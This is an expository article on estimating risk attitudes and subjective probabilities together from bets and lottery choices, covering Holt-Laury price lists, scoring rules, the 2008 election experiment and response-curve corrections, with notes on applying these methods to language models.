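# Estimating risk preferences and subjective beliefs together from language model choices

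## Why a bet does not by itself reveal a degree of belief

Joint estimation of risk preferences and beliefs is a statistical method that uses an agent's choices to estimate both how likely the agent thinks an event is and how much it values the prizes at stake. Experimental economists developed the method with human subjects, and researchers have since applied it to large language models. We can ask a person or a model for a probability, but the answer may not match how they act, so their choices provide a second kind of evidence. A long tradition in statistics, associated with Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, treats a probability as a price at which an agent would trade. But that price depends on the agent's attitude to risk as well as its belief, and joint estimation is a way to separate the two.

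Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays $100 if some event E happens, such as a candidate winning next week's election, and nothing otherwise. Nobody has told the agent the probability of E, so it has to rely on its own view. The agent's credence, written π, is the probability of E implied by its choices or reports. An event bet is a choice or report whose payoff depends on an event like E, whose probability the agent hasn't been told. Suppose also that the agent considers the ticket exactly as good as a sure $40. Economists call this amount the ticket's certainty equivalent.

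If the agent cares only about the average payoff, the ticket is worth π times $100, and its credence must be 0.40. Economists call such an agent risk neutral. Many people are not: they would take a smaller sure sum over a gamble with a higher average. Expected utility theory allows for this by giving every sum of money x a utility u(x). The agent weights the utility of each possible prize by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. A common form for the utility function is

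u(x) = x^(1-r)/(1-r)

where r is the utility curvature. At r = 0 the function is a straight line and the agent is risk neutral. With r above 0 each further dollar adds less than the one before, which makes the agent risk averse, and with r below 0 it seeks risk. (At r = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm of x takes its place.)

The $40 valuation means that the utility of $40 equals the expected utility of the ticket. For r below 1 the utility of nothing is zero, the constants cancel, and what remains is

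π = (40/100)^(1-r)

This gives 0.40 at r = 0, as before, 0.53 at r = 0.3, and 0.63 at r = 0.5. A risk-seeking agent with r = -0.5 who also values the ticket at $40 has a credence of only 0.25. One valuation therefore fits a curve of pairs (π, r), from agents who think E unlikely to agents who think it likely and dislike risk. A bigger prize does not narrow down the pairs, because with this utility function the same agent would value a $200 ticket at $80, and the ratio of 0.4 gives the same equation.

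According to *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010), an observer can infer a person's belief from their bets by either assuming their risk attitude or estimating it along with the belief.

### Adding a choice with known odds

Estimating r calls for a lottery choice, a choice between gambles whose probabilities are stated in the question. If the agent is indifferent between $25 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, then 0.25^(1-r) = 0.5, so r = 0.5. This equation does not contain the agent's credence in E, so the lottery choice can determine r on its own. Substituting r = 0.5 into the equation for the ticket then reduces the curve to one point, where π = 0.63.

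Any mistake about r now carries over into π. Differentiating the ticket equation gives

dπ/dr = -π ln(0.4)

or about 0.92 times π. At π = 0.63 the slope is 0.58, so an error of 0.1 in r moves the credence by about 0.06. If the lottery evidence says only that r lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the credence could be anything from 0.58 to 0.69. The damage varies with the bet. For a ticket that the agent values at $90 the slope is only 0.10, and the same error in r moves the credence by 0.01. Andersen and colleagues give this as a reason for fitting risk attitude and belief together: an agent's answer may look precise while the credence behind it remains uncertain, and a joint fit passes the uncertainty about r on to π.

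### Reading curvature from a price list

Exact indifference is hard to observe. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, instead gave subjects a list of ten choices between two options. In every row, Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options, and it rises from 1 in 10 in the first row to certainty in the last. Option A has the higher average payoff in the first four rows, by $0.16 in row 4, and Option B has the higher average payoff from row 5 on, by $0.18 in row 5. A risk-neutral agent therefore picks Option A, the safer option, four times and then switches to Option B, while a more risk-averse agent switches later.

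The row where a person switches from A to B gives a range for r. If someone chooses A in the first six rows and B in the remaining four, their choice in row 6 requires r to be above 0.41, and their choice in row 7 requires it to be below 0.68. The table gives the ranges for the most common patterns, with the share of Holt and Laury's subjects who showed each pattern. The last column applies each range to the $40 ticket.

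| Safe choices | Range of r | Share, prizes as listed | Share, prizes 20 times larger, paid in cash | Credence implied by the $40 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | -0.49 to -0.15 | 6% | 4% | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| 4 | -0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% | 0.75 to 0.97 |

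A single list of lotteries gives only a rough estimate of credence. Six safe choices leave a credence range 0.17 wide, and seven leave a wider one, so a serious study needs more lotteries.

The table also shows r rising with the stakes. The average number of safe choices went from 5.2 at the listed prizes to 6.0 when Holt and Laury multiplied them by 20, and to 7.2 in a small group with prizes 90 times larger. An r measured over a few dollars is therefore a poor guide to a $100 bet, and Andersen and colleagues made sure that both kinds of task covered prizes from $0 to $100. The increase appeared only when subjects could win real money. With hypothetical prizes of the same sizes, the average stayed near five safe choices. Language models aren't paid their winnings either, so a model's r describes its choices among hypothetical payoffs.

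### The roulette wheel and the horse race

The best-known way of combining known and unknown probabilities comes from a 1963 paper by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. Savage had shown in 1954 how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences among bets on uncertain events alone, but his derivation is complex and needs a very rich set of events. Several authors, some of them before Anscombe and Aumann, found simpler derivations by adding a device with known chances. Anscombe and Aumann's version combines a roulette wheel, whose chances are known, with a horse race, whose chances are not. Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, give the steps in the order a practitioner would take them. The practitioner first infers the utilities of the prizes from the agent's choices among roulette lotteries. The practitioner then fixes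 a good prize and a bad one, and finds the roulette chance p at which the agent is indifferent between winning the good prize if a certain horse wins and winning it with probability p. That p is the agent's probability that the horse will win. The practitioner can then use the utilities and probabilities to calculate the value of any other bet on the race.

The second step needs no utility function because both options offer the same two prizes. The agent with the $40 ticket and a credence of 0.63 would swap it for a 63% roulette chance of $100, whatever its r. Andersen and colleagues argue for estimating r anyway, because this kind of matching requires the experimenter to find an exact point of indifference, and methods that avoid any correction for risk require each subject to do specially paired tasks, which is not always possible outside the laboratory. Joint estimation is less demanding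 because it can use event bets in other forms, including reports under a scoring rule (a payment schedule that turns a reported probability into a bet), and the lottery choices can even come from different people drawn from the same population.

### Allowing for noisy choices

Real agents do not switch cleanly. In the first round of low-stakes choices, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects went back to the safe option after having left it, which no value of r can explain. Estimation therefore needs a rule that makes better options more probable without making them certain. For a choice between A and B, the softmax rule is

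P(A) = exp(λ EU(A)) / (exp(λ EU(A)) + exp(λ EU(B)))

where EU stands for expected utility and λ is the agent's sensitivity to it. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes ever closer to always taking the better option. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, writes this parameter as α, while Andersen and colleagues use its inverse, a noise term μ.

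The value of λ can be interpreted only once the utility scale is fixed, because doubling every utility and halving λ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Helzner sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. On that scale, an agent with r = 0.5 assigns a utility of 0.63 to a sure $40 and 0.50 to a 50% chance of $100. The agent takes the sure money 79% of the time when λ = 10 and almost always when λ = 50.

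For the ticket on E against a sure amount c, the log-odds of taking the ticket come to

λ (π - (c/100)^(1-r))

The log-odds are zero at the certainty equivalent, where the agent is equally likely to choose the ticket or the cash. There are now three unknowns. If the softmax rule were exactly right, a great many choices between the ticket and different amounts of cash, c, would determine all three, because the log-odds are λπ when c is $0 and -λ(1-π) when c is $100. But the estimate would then depend on how often the agent makes mistakes such as turning down a free ticket. Such mistakes are rare, and the softmax rule is only a convenient guess about the noise. Helzner's simulations of event bets, which use a more elaborate model of belief, show a similar problem. At realistic sample sizes, they recover the sensitivity well but separate beliefs from utilities poorly, since a change in one can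 offset a change in the other.

### The transfer assumption

Applying the r estimated from lottery choices to the event bets requires the transfer assumption, which is that the same risk attitude governs both. This assumption does not follow from the algebra. Andersen and colleagues make it by using one utility function for both tasks. Helzner adds a stronger version, in which λ is also the same for both, and calls it a substantive assumption that one could test.

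Sarin and Wakker warn that an agent who follows expected utility when choosing among roulette lotteries, where the odds are known, may still depart from it when the odds are unknown. They cite examples that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In the best known, a person would rather bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix, and would also rather bet on black from the first urn. No single credence about the second urn can explain both choices, because red and black would each need a probability below one half.

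Aversion to unknown odds can look like ordinary risk aversion. Suppose an agent whose lottery choices show r = 0.5 values "$100 if E" and "$100 if not E" at $16 each. An observer who sees only the two bets and assumes that the credences sum to one will conclude that π = 0.5 and r = 0.62. These values fit both answers perfectly, but the value of r is wrong. Using r = 0.5 from the lotteries gives a credence of 0.4 for each side. The credences sum to 0.8, which suggests that something besides curvature is lowering the value of the bets. A choice battery, meaning a planned set of lottery choices and event bets for the same agent, can therefore expose some failures of transfer if it includes bets on both sides of an event.

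Other failures leave no such sign in a single bet. For the $40 ticket, r = 0.5 from the lotteries gave a corrected credence of 0.63. If the agent's bets actually follow r = 0.3, its true credence is 0.53, so the corrected figure is too high but still closer than the raw 0.40. If the bets follow r = 0, the raw figure was right and the correction adds an error of 0.23. When the r behind the bets is below about 0.28, the corrected credence is further from the truth than the raw one. A language model whose risk attitude changes with the wording or domain of a question could be above or below that value.

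## Bets on the 2008 US presidential election: the method as first worked out

Andersen and colleagues tried estimating risk attitudes and beliefs together with 140 students at the University of Central Florida in the last week of October 2008, just before the US presidential election. The students placed bets on the election and also chose between lotteries with stated odds, because the method needs both kinds of choice. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2007) had proposed the method about a year earlier. After several working papers, the election study was published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* in 2014. The figures below come from the June 2010 version, which gives the design, equations and estimates in full.

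### What the students did

Each student first took the Eyes Test, a 36-question test of how well people can read someone's state of mind from their eyes. They then made seven event bets, knowing that the experimenters would pay out only one, chosen at random. For the first three, they watched a bingo cage spin and bet on whether the ball drawn would be orange or white. The fourth was on whether a man drawn at random from the session had scored higher on the Eyes Test than a woman drawn at random. The last three were on the election: whether a Democrat or a Republican would win, whether the winner would lead the popular vote by at least 5 percentage points, and whether the lead would be at least 10 points.

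Students placed each bet by moving a slider to a whole percentage between 0% and 100%. As the slider moved, two bars on the screen showed what they would earn if the event happened and if it did not. According to the instructions, no single choice was right for everyone, because a bet depends on both how likely a person thinks the event is and how willing they are to take risks.

The lottery choices came last. Each student chose between two lotteries 45 times, in three blocks of 15, with prizes up to $1 in one block, $10 in another and $100 in the third. In a sample pair from the instructions, one lottery offered a 40% chance of $5 and a 60% chance of $15, and the other offered a 50% chance of $5, a 40% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $15. The experimenters again paid out one choice at random. Students earned about $90 on average from the two paid tasks, though one earned $3 and another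 $205.

The experiment produced 6,300 lottery choices but only 140 reports on each event. The estimates of risk attitudes from the lottery choices are therefore much more precise than the estimates of beliefs from the reports.

### How a report becomes a bet

Half the students reported under the quadratic scoring rule. A student who reports a probability θ for event A receives

$100 - $100(1-θ)² if A happens, and

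$100 - $100θ² if it does not.

A report of 75% pays $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't. A report of 100% pays $100 or nothing, and a report of 50% pays $75 either way.

A risk-neutral student does best by reporting their credence. If the credence is π, reporting θ instead lowers the expected payoff by $100(θ-π)², so a report that is 10 points off costs only $1 on average. In many earlier experiments, the maximum payoff was less than $1, so the same mistake cost subjects less than a cent. Andersen and colleagues chose $100 because they doubted that such small stakes could produce precise reports.

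A risk-averse student will give up some expected payoff to bring the two possible payoffs closer together. The best report maximises

π u(100 - 100(1-θ)²) + (1-π) u(100 - 100θ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

π (1-θ) u'(100 - 100(1-θ)²) = (1-π) θ u'(100 - 100θ²)

where u' is marginal utility, the value of a little more money. For a student who reports 75%, this becomes

π/(1-π) = [θ/(1-θ)] × u'(43.75)/u'(93.75), with θ = 0.75

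The first factor is 3. For a risk-neutral student the second factor is 1, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the credence is 0.75. With r = 0.5, marginal utility is proportional to 1/√x and the second factor is √(93.75/43.75), or 1.46. The odds rise to 4.39 to 1, and the credence is about 0.81. This student thinks the event is more likely than the report suggests, and moved the report toward the safer 50%.

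The other half of the students reported under the linear scoring rule, which pays $100θ if the event happens and $100(1-θ) if it does not. Experimenters like this rule because it is easy to explain. Decision theorists like it less, because a risk-neutral student should report either 0% or 100% unless their credence is exactly 50%. With risk aversion the best report lies in between, and satisfies

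π/(1-π) = u'(100(1-θ))/u'(100θ)

For the utility function with constant r, the right-hand side is [θ/(1-θ)]^r. The table applies both formulas at r = 0.5.

| Report | Quadratic rule pays | Credence at r = 0.5 | Linear rule pays | Credence at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 or $75 | 0.50 | $50 or $50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | $84 or $64 | 0.63 | $60 or $40 | 0.55 |
| 75% | $93.75 or $43.75 | 0.81 | $75 or $25 | 0.63 |
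| 90% | $99 or $19 | 0.95 | $90 or $10 | 0.75 |

Correcting for risk aversion moves the estimated credence away from 50% under the quadratic rule and toward 50% under the linear rule when r is below 1. In that range, a student's report under the linear rule is more extreme than their credence. When r is exactly 1, the two are equal. Andersen and colleagues write that risk aversion biases reports toward 50% under both rules, so that correcting for it always moves the credence away from 50%. Under the linear rule, the bias they describe exists only relative to the all-or-nothing report of a risk-neutral student. In the linear half of the data, a correction away from 50% can come only from noise in the reports, which the model also allows for and which pulls their average toward 50%.

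Andersen and colleagues argue that risk aversion can distort reports without being obvious in the data, because only extreme risk aversion drives people all the way to 50%. The student with r = 0.5, for example, reports 75% when their credence is 0.81, and nothing in that report looks unusual. Andersen and colleagues were replying to Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher, who argued in 2003 that risk aversion didn't matter in practice, because it would show up as a cluster of reports at 50% and their data had none.

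### The model, step by step

Risk aversion rises with the stakes, as Holt and Laury found, and the prizes in this experiment ran from nothing to $100. Andersen and colleagues therefore use a more flexible utility function, which Holt and Laury had also used. Economists call it expo-power utility:

u(y) = [1 - exp(-a y^(1-r))]/a

where y is the prize. The usual measure of how much an agent dislikes risk at a given prize is relative risk aversion. Under the simpler function it equals r at every prize. Under expo-power utility it is

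r + a(1-r) y^(1-r)

so r alone sets it at the smallest prizes, and a positive a makes it climb as the prizes grow. As a approaches zero, the simpler function returns.

The model then turns the expected utilities (EU) of the left and right lotteries into a probability of choosing the right one:

P(right) = exp(EU_R/(νμ)) / (exp(EU_L/(νμ)) + exp(EU_R/(νμ)))

This is the softmax rule with the noise term μ (equal to 1/λ) and one new term, ν, the utility of the best prize in the pair minus the utility of the worst. Nathaniel Wilcox proposed dividing by ν so that the same μ could apply to a choice over cents and a choice over $100. The division expresses one lottery's advantage as a fraction of the largest advantage possible in that pair. At μ = 0.07, students choose an option that is ahead by 5% of that maximum about 67% of the time, and one that is ahead by 20% about 95% of the time.

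The model treats a report in the same way, except that the slider offers 101 options. Each possible report k is a bet with two payoffs, so it has an expected utility EU_k that depends on the credence π. The probability of the report θ is

P(θ) = exp(EU_θ/(νμ)) / Σ exp(EU_k/(νμ))

with the sum running over k = 0%, 1%, and so on up to 100%. A student is most likely to choose the best report, but reports close to it are nearly as good and therefore nearly as likely.

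The joint log-likelihood adds the two kinds of evidence:

ln L(r, a, μ, π) = Σ ln P(lottery choice; r, a, μ) + Σ ln P(report; r, a, μ, π)

A computer searches for the values of the four parameters that maximize this total, fitting each event separately. The credence π does not appear in the first sum, so the lottery choices identify r and a, meaning that enough choices would fix both values. If the noise is the same in both tasks, the lottery choices also identify μ. The reports then identify π, which they cannot do alone because, as with the $40 ticket, a single report fits a whole curve of pairs of credence and curvature. Helzner's model for language models, which works from event bets, has a harder identification problem.

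In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) correct reports without joint estimation, using a response curve that they measure on events with known chances. Andersen and colleagues consider this approach elegant but narrower, because the same people must do the same task under both known and unknown chances.

### The students' attitudes to risk

The lottery choices alone give r = 0.30 (standard error 0.03) and a = 0.03. The students were therefore mildly risk averse over small sums and more so over larger ones, with relative risk aversion of 0.49 at $25, 0.61 at $50, 0.71 at $75 and 0.81 at $100.

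These figures describe the group. Andersen and colleagues also let r and a vary with a student's sex, age group, grades and level of study, and found r to be 0.14 higher for women. Two students who share all four traits get the same r even if their choices differed. With 45 choices each, separate estimates for each student would have been possible but rough.

### From raw reports to credences

The table shows the average report on each event and the credence that Andersen and colleagues infer from the reports under expected utility. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

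| Event | Average report | Credence under expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Man outscores woman on the Eyes Test | 43% | 42% (38% to 46%) |
| Democrat wins the presidency | 71% | 80% (74% to 87%) |
| Winner leads by 5 points or more | 59% | 62% (57% to 67%) |
| Winner leads by 10 points or more | 28% | 18% (11% to 25%) |

The corrections are small for reports near 50% and grow as the reports move away from it. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 59% pays $83.19 or $65.19. Marginal utility is similar at those two amounts, so risk aversion has little effect. A report of 71% pays $91.59 or $49.59, which are far enough apart for risk aversion to matter. With the lottery estimates of r and a, the quadratic formula corrects a report of 71% to a credence of 79%, and a report of 28% to one of 20%. The full model gives 80% and 18%, so the simple formula comes close to it.

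The linear rule would need a different explanation, because without noise the same estimates turn a linear-rule report of 71% into a credence of only 63%. With μ at 0.07 and a credence of 80%, the model predicts an average report of about 68% under the quadratic rule and 78% under the linear rule. The actual averages were 69% and 74%, and this was the only event for which the two groups' reports differed significantly (p = 0.011). The actual gap is in the predicted direction but only half as large.

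After correcting for risk, Andersen and colleagues find no significant difference between the rules and recommend the linear one for its simplicity. Their evidence that the rules agree is weak. In the detailed estimates for the 5-point margin, the confidence interval for the linear rule's effect is so wide that a typical young man in the sample could have a credence anywhere from 34% to 93% under that rule.

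Andersen and colleagues point to the Iowa Presidential Market, where people traded contracts on the result, as evidence that 80% is closer than 71% to what the students believed about Obama's chances. Prices there that week implied a chance of around 85%, and an Irish bookmaker had begun paying out on Obama bets on 17 October. The raw figure of 71% looks too low for people who had followed the news, and correcting it for risk aversion closes more than half of the gap to the market price. But the students may have been less sure than the traders. The market price also needs correcting, since traders are risk averse too, and Andersen and colleagues expect that correction to raise it above 85%.

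The bingo cages could have provided a better test. The experimenters knew how many balls of each colour were in each cage, and the students could see them spinning. If the students judged the mix correctly on average, a good correction should bring their reports closer to the true proportion. Andersen and colleagues leave these three bets out of their analysis, so they never compare a corrected credence with a known chance.

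The method also assigns a single credence to people who plainly disagreed. The students' reports on the presidency had a standard deviation of 21 points, and the model has to treat any variation that their recorded traits don't explain as noise around one shared belief. *Inferring Beliefs as Subjectively Imprecise Probabilities*, a later paper by Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, instead estimates belief as a distribution, again from a series of lottery choices followed by a series of bets.

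### The same reports under a different theory

Expected utility theory assumes that people weight each prize by its probability. John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility theory, from 1982, allows them to distort the probabilities as well. In a bet with two prizes, the better prize gets a decision weight w(p) instead of its probability p, and the worse prize gets the remainder. Andersen and colleagues use the form

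w(p) = p^γ

and estimate γ = 0.72 from the lottery choices. A student with this γ treats a 50% chance of the better prize as if it were 61%. That optimism makes gambles more attractive, so the model needs a more curved utility function to explain the same cautious choices. The estimate of r rises from 0.30 to 0.49, and that of a from 0.03 to 0.07.

The report now reveals a decision weight, so the analyst must undo the weighting to recover the credence. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* addresses the same problem for tailored scoring rules, which adjust the payments in advance to suit an agent's utility function. Andersen and colleagues assume that people distort an unknown probability exactly as they distort a stated one, which extends the transfer assumption to the probability weighting function.

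The students' inferred credence in an Obama victory is 93% under rank-dependent utility and 80% under expected utility. For a 10-point margin, it is 5% under rank-dependent utility and 18% under expected utility. The credence for the 5-point margin moves only from 62% to 65%, and the Eyes Test stays at 42%. The choice of theory can therefore change the inferred credence in an Obama victory by 13 points with the same data. The standard error of 3 points on the 80% figure does not include this uncertainty, because it is conditional on expected utility being the right theory.

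Here, the evidence for choosing between the theories comes from the lotteries. Expected utility is the special case with γ = 1, and letting γ vary improves the log-likelihood of the lottery choices by 17.7, far more than chance would produce. In the joint fit for the presidency the improvement is 16.9, so the reports on Obama add no support for letting γ vary, although that is the theory that most changes how those reports are interpreted.

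The rank-dependent credences are also much less precise. Their confidence interval for the presidency starts at 75%, and the computation was too unreliable near certainty to give an upper limit. For the 10-point margin, the interval extends to 23%. Both intervals exclude the raw averages but include the expected-utility estimates, so the evidence that the two theories give different credences here is weaker than Andersen and colleagues suggest when they call the inferred probabilities significantly different in their abstract.

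Another reason for caution about the estimates of 93% and 5% is that a shortcut calculation gives figures 20 points away from them. Under the quadratic rule, the rank-dependent estimates of r and a turn a report of 71% into a decision weight of 0.80 on a Democratic victory. Undoing the weighting gives 0.80^(1/0.72), or 73%. The same steps give about 25% for the 10-point margin. These figures are closer to 50% than the expected-utility ones because optimism offsets most of the effect of risk aversion. Under expected utility, the same shortcut came within 2 points of the published estimates.

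Part of the difference may come from how the model behaves around 50%. Below that point the student earns more if the event does not happen, so the optimistic weight jumps from one outcome to the other. Andersen and colleagues warn that with strong enough probability weighting this jump can "wreak havoc" with the inference, but they consider the weighting in their data too mild to cause this. Until someone explains the difference, 93% and 5% are better treated as evidence that the results depend on the model than as estimates of what the students believed.

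### Two estimates for the 5-point margin

Under expected utility, the main results give a credence of 0.62 for the 5-point margin, with a standard error of 0.023. A later passage on the effect of uncertain risk attitudes gives 0.730 for the same event under the same assumption, with a standard error of 0.079. Andersen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is the noise term, μ. The model as described has one μ for both tasks, but the detailed estimates for this event, which also let the parameters vary with students' traits, have one of 0.07 for the lottery choices and another of 0.23 for the reports. In those estimates, the credence is 0.77 for a male undergraduate aged 22 or under with average grades who reports under the quadratic rule, and 0.61 for an otherwise similar woman. A figure of 0.73 for the whole sample would fall between the two.

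If students moved the slider entirely at random, their average report would be 50% whatever they believed. So the more random their reports, the further above 50% their credence must be to produce an average of 59%. The next table shows what the model predicts for each pair of values, using r and a from the lottery choices and dividing by the utility range from $0 to $100.

| | Average report, quadratic | Average report, linear | Standard deviation, quadratic | Standard deviation, linear |
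|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.62, μ = 0.07 | 57% | 62% | 17 points | 20 points |
| Credence 0.73, μ = 0.23 | 58% | 61% | 24 points | 25 points |
| Students' reports | 59% | 58% | 23 points | 26 points |

Both pairs predict averages close to the real ones, but the second pair predicts the spread much more accurately. This makes it plausible, though not proven, that 0.730 came from a model with two noise terms. It also suggests that 0.730 is the better estimate if the students shared one credence. If they held different beliefs, some of the spread is disagreement, and the model with two noise terms overstates how carelessly they reported.

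A μ of 0.23 corresponds to a sensitivity λ of about 4, compared with 14 for the lottery choices. Helzner's stronger version of the transfer assumption, in which λ is the same for both tasks, may therefore fail even in this human experiment. This is uncertain because the 95% interval for the reports' μ runs from 0.03 to 0.43, which includes the lottery value of 0.07. Even so, using two noise terms instead of one changes the credence by 11 points, more than correcting for risk aversion does for any of the four events under expected utility.

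### How uncertainty about risk carries over to belief

Andersen and colleagues use the 0.730 estimate to show why an analyst should estimate all the parameters together. When they do this, the standard error of the credence is 0.079. When they instead fix every other parameter at its best-fitting value, the credence stays at 0.730 and its standard error falls to 0.054. The second standard error is too small because it treats the students' risk attitudes and noise as known. Comparing the squared standard errors shows that more than half of the variance in the full estimate comes from uncertainty about those parameters.

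They attribute this to uncertainty about risk attitudes, but r itself can explain very little of it. When they raise r by 0.05 and hold the rest fixed, the credence goes from 0.730 to 0.728. When they lower it by 0.05, the credence goes to 0.735. At that rate, an error of 0.03 in r, the standard error from the lottery choices, changes the credence by about 0.002. The missing uncertainty is about 0.058. (The credence falls as r rises because a stays fixed. Under the expo-power formula, raising r alone by 0.05 lowers relative risk aversion at $75 by about 0.06, and with less risk aversion at the larger prizes a report of 59% implies a slightly lower credence under either scoring rule.)

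The noise in the reports is a better candidate. In the comparison above, raising μ from 0.07 to 0.23 moved the credence by 0.11. The standard error of the reports' μ is 0.10, so a typical error would move the credence by about 0.07, which is roughly the amount needed. The general point about fitting the parameters together still holds, but in this experiment an analyst would have lost little by fixing r in advance. Fixing the noise would have made the analyst much too confident.

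The effect of r is small partly because the event chosen for the demonstration drew reports near 50%, which barely respond to r, and partly because r was estimated from 6,300 lottery choices. It also depends on the transfer assumption, that students had the same r when they bet on the election as when they chose between lotteries. The standard error of 0.03 measures only how precisely the lottery choices reveal the r behind them, so it does not account for a different r in the election bets. Andersen and colleagues think it plausible that people are averse to unknown odds as well as to risk.

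An error of that kind could be far larger than 0.03. If r is constant and there is no noise, a report of 71% under the quadratic rule implies a credence of 64% at r = -0.5, 71% at r = 0 and 82% at r = 1. More lottery choices would not show which value of r applied to the students' bets.

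## Correcting reports with a response curve instead of a utility function

Andersen and colleagues had to assume that their students had the same risk attitude in two different tasks, choosing between lotteries and moving a slider. Offerman and colleagues use a single task, in which subjects make reports about events with known chances and events with unknown ones. The first set of reports shows how far a person's reports deviate from the known chances, and the analyst uses those deviations to correct the same person's other reports without needing a utility function.

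### Stock prices and dice

*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of "A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians"*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, contains the instructions their subjects read. Each subject judged 120 statements. For the first 100, they saw a graph of a real share price from January to June of an unnamed year and judged whether the price on 31 December lay inside a coloured band. The last 20 were about the roll of two ten-sided dice, for example that the result would fall between 1 and 25.

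Both parts used the same score table, the quadratic scoring rule scaled to 10,000 points. A report of 30% earned 5,100 points if the statement was true and 9,100 if it was false. A report on the dice is a lottery choice, because the subject knows the odds and picks one pair of payoffs from the table.

The instructions also used an example to show subjects that accurate reports earn more. If snow fell in Amsterdam in 35 Marches out of 100, a person who reported 35% every year would earn 772,500 points in total, and one who reported 30% would earn 770,000. Subjects who still shaded their reports probably weren't misreading the table. But the difference is only 25 points per statement, or 5 cents at 500 points to the euro, so careless reports cost little.

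Offerman and colleagues ran three versions of their experiment. In the first, they paid subjects for one randomly drawn statement. In the second, they added up all 120 scores, which lets good and bad luck cancel and reduces the effect of risk aversion. In the third, they also added up the scores but asked subjects to report a number, without using the word "probability". Comparing the last two versions shows whether that word alone affects how people respond.

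### Building the curve and reading it backwards

*Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) tested an earlier form of the method on 21 subjects. The subjects saw 20 coin tosses and reported how likely it was that the coin was "false", meaning each toss repeated the previous result with probability 0.7. They then chose nine times from a list of 21 gambles with stated odds. The gambles were the payoff pairs that the scoring rule assigns to reports of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, so picking a gamble amounted to making a report. If a subject facing an 80% chance picks the pair for a 70% report, the analyst interprets that subject's reports of 70% as a credence of 80%.

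One subject picked, on average, the gamble for 62.5% when the stated chance was 60%, and the gamble for 77.5% when it was 70%. (The half steps arise because most chances came up twice, with the columns swapped.) Suppose this subject reports 70% for a coin. That report lies between the two points, and a straight line between them gives a credence of

60% + 10% × (70 - 62.5)/(77.5 - 62.5) = 65%

This subject exaggerates, so the correction moves the report toward 50%. Under expected utility, the same two points imply r values of about -0.3 and -0.45, and the gambles are too widely spaced to show whether r differs between them. Correcting with the response curve doesn't require knowing this, or knowing whether the exaggeration comes from a taste for risk or from distorted probabilities, since the curve includes both. In the election study, allowing for distorted probabilities moved the inferred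 credence in an Obama victory by 13 points.

The inversion works only where the curve rises. Sonnemans and Offerman dropped three of 21 subjects because their curves fell at some point. Where a curve was flat, they took the midpoint of the flat stretch. The subject above chose the gamble for a report of 100% when the stated chance was 90%, so they would correct that subject's report of 100% to 95%.

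A flat stretch around 50% loses more information, and it seems to be common. In the dice part of the 2009 experiment, the 93 subjects reported exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, three times the 5% expected from accurate reporting. Pessimistic probability weighting can explain this. A report of 50% pays the same whether or not the event happens, a higher report is a bet on the event, and a lower one is a bet against it. Someone who gives the better prize less weight than its probability will bet on either side only if the chance of winning is far enough above 50%. With w(p) = p^1.2 and no utility curvature, such a person reports 50% for every chance from 44% to 56%, so the analyst cannot tell which credence in that range the person holds.

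### How large the corrections are

Sonnemans and Offerman found small corrections. The corrected credence was within 5 points of the report in 79% of cases and identical to it in 33%. The average absolute difference was 3.6 points, although one subject's was about 10 points. Because people erred in different directions, the group average barely moved, from 60.8% to 60.3%. The subjects misjudged the coins by much more than this. A correct calculation would have given 45.9% on average.

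These figures do not show that the election study overcorrected by turning an average report of 71% into a credence of 80%. A subject could earn at most 1.25 guilders, or about 56 US cents, from one coin, while the students in Florida could win $100, and risk aversion rises with real stakes. Sonnemans and Offerman also paid for every report, so much of the risk averaged out.

Probabilities are additive, so one test of the correction is whether it makes reported beliefs additive. If a subject's credence is 0.2 that the share price ends in one band and 0.3 that it ends in another, their credence that it ends in either must be 0.5. Offerman and colleagues report that the correction in the 2009 experiment reduced violations of this rule but did not eliminate them. In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) likewise found that correcting for risk aversion made reports about a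 two-player game more additive.

### What the method requires, and whether a language model can supply it

Andersen and colleagues object to requiring identical tasks and stakes for the same person, and that requirement is an obstacle in field studies. A bank's customers, for example, won't respond to 20 statements about dice so that an economist can correct their forecasts.

The requirement is easy to meet with a language model. The same model can answer every question, and a researcher can ask each one in a fresh context so that no answer influences the next. The researcher can also easily include a few hundred dice statements, which would give a much finer curve than nine gambles or 20 rolls. Repeating each statement would average out much of the noise that led Sonnemans and Offerman to drop three subjects.

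The harder problem is that a model can answer the dice questions by recognising them. A stated range of 1 to 25 reveals the number 25, and a model that has learned about the quadratic rule may report the true chance because doing so maximises the average score. Its response curve would then be a straight diagonal and the correction would be zero, even if it shaded its reports about elections heavily. Human subjects could do the same after the lesson about snow. A researcher can test for this by rewording the questions, as Offerman and colleagues did when they removed the word "probability". If the curve changes with the wording, it is unclear which version to apply to the event bets.

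When a researcher designs the questions, the response curve is therefore the better starting point with a language model, because it avoids the choice between expected utility and competing theories. The researcher still needs joint estimation when the bets already exist in some other form, such as a record of a software agent's purchases.

### Attitudes that depend on the source of uncertainty

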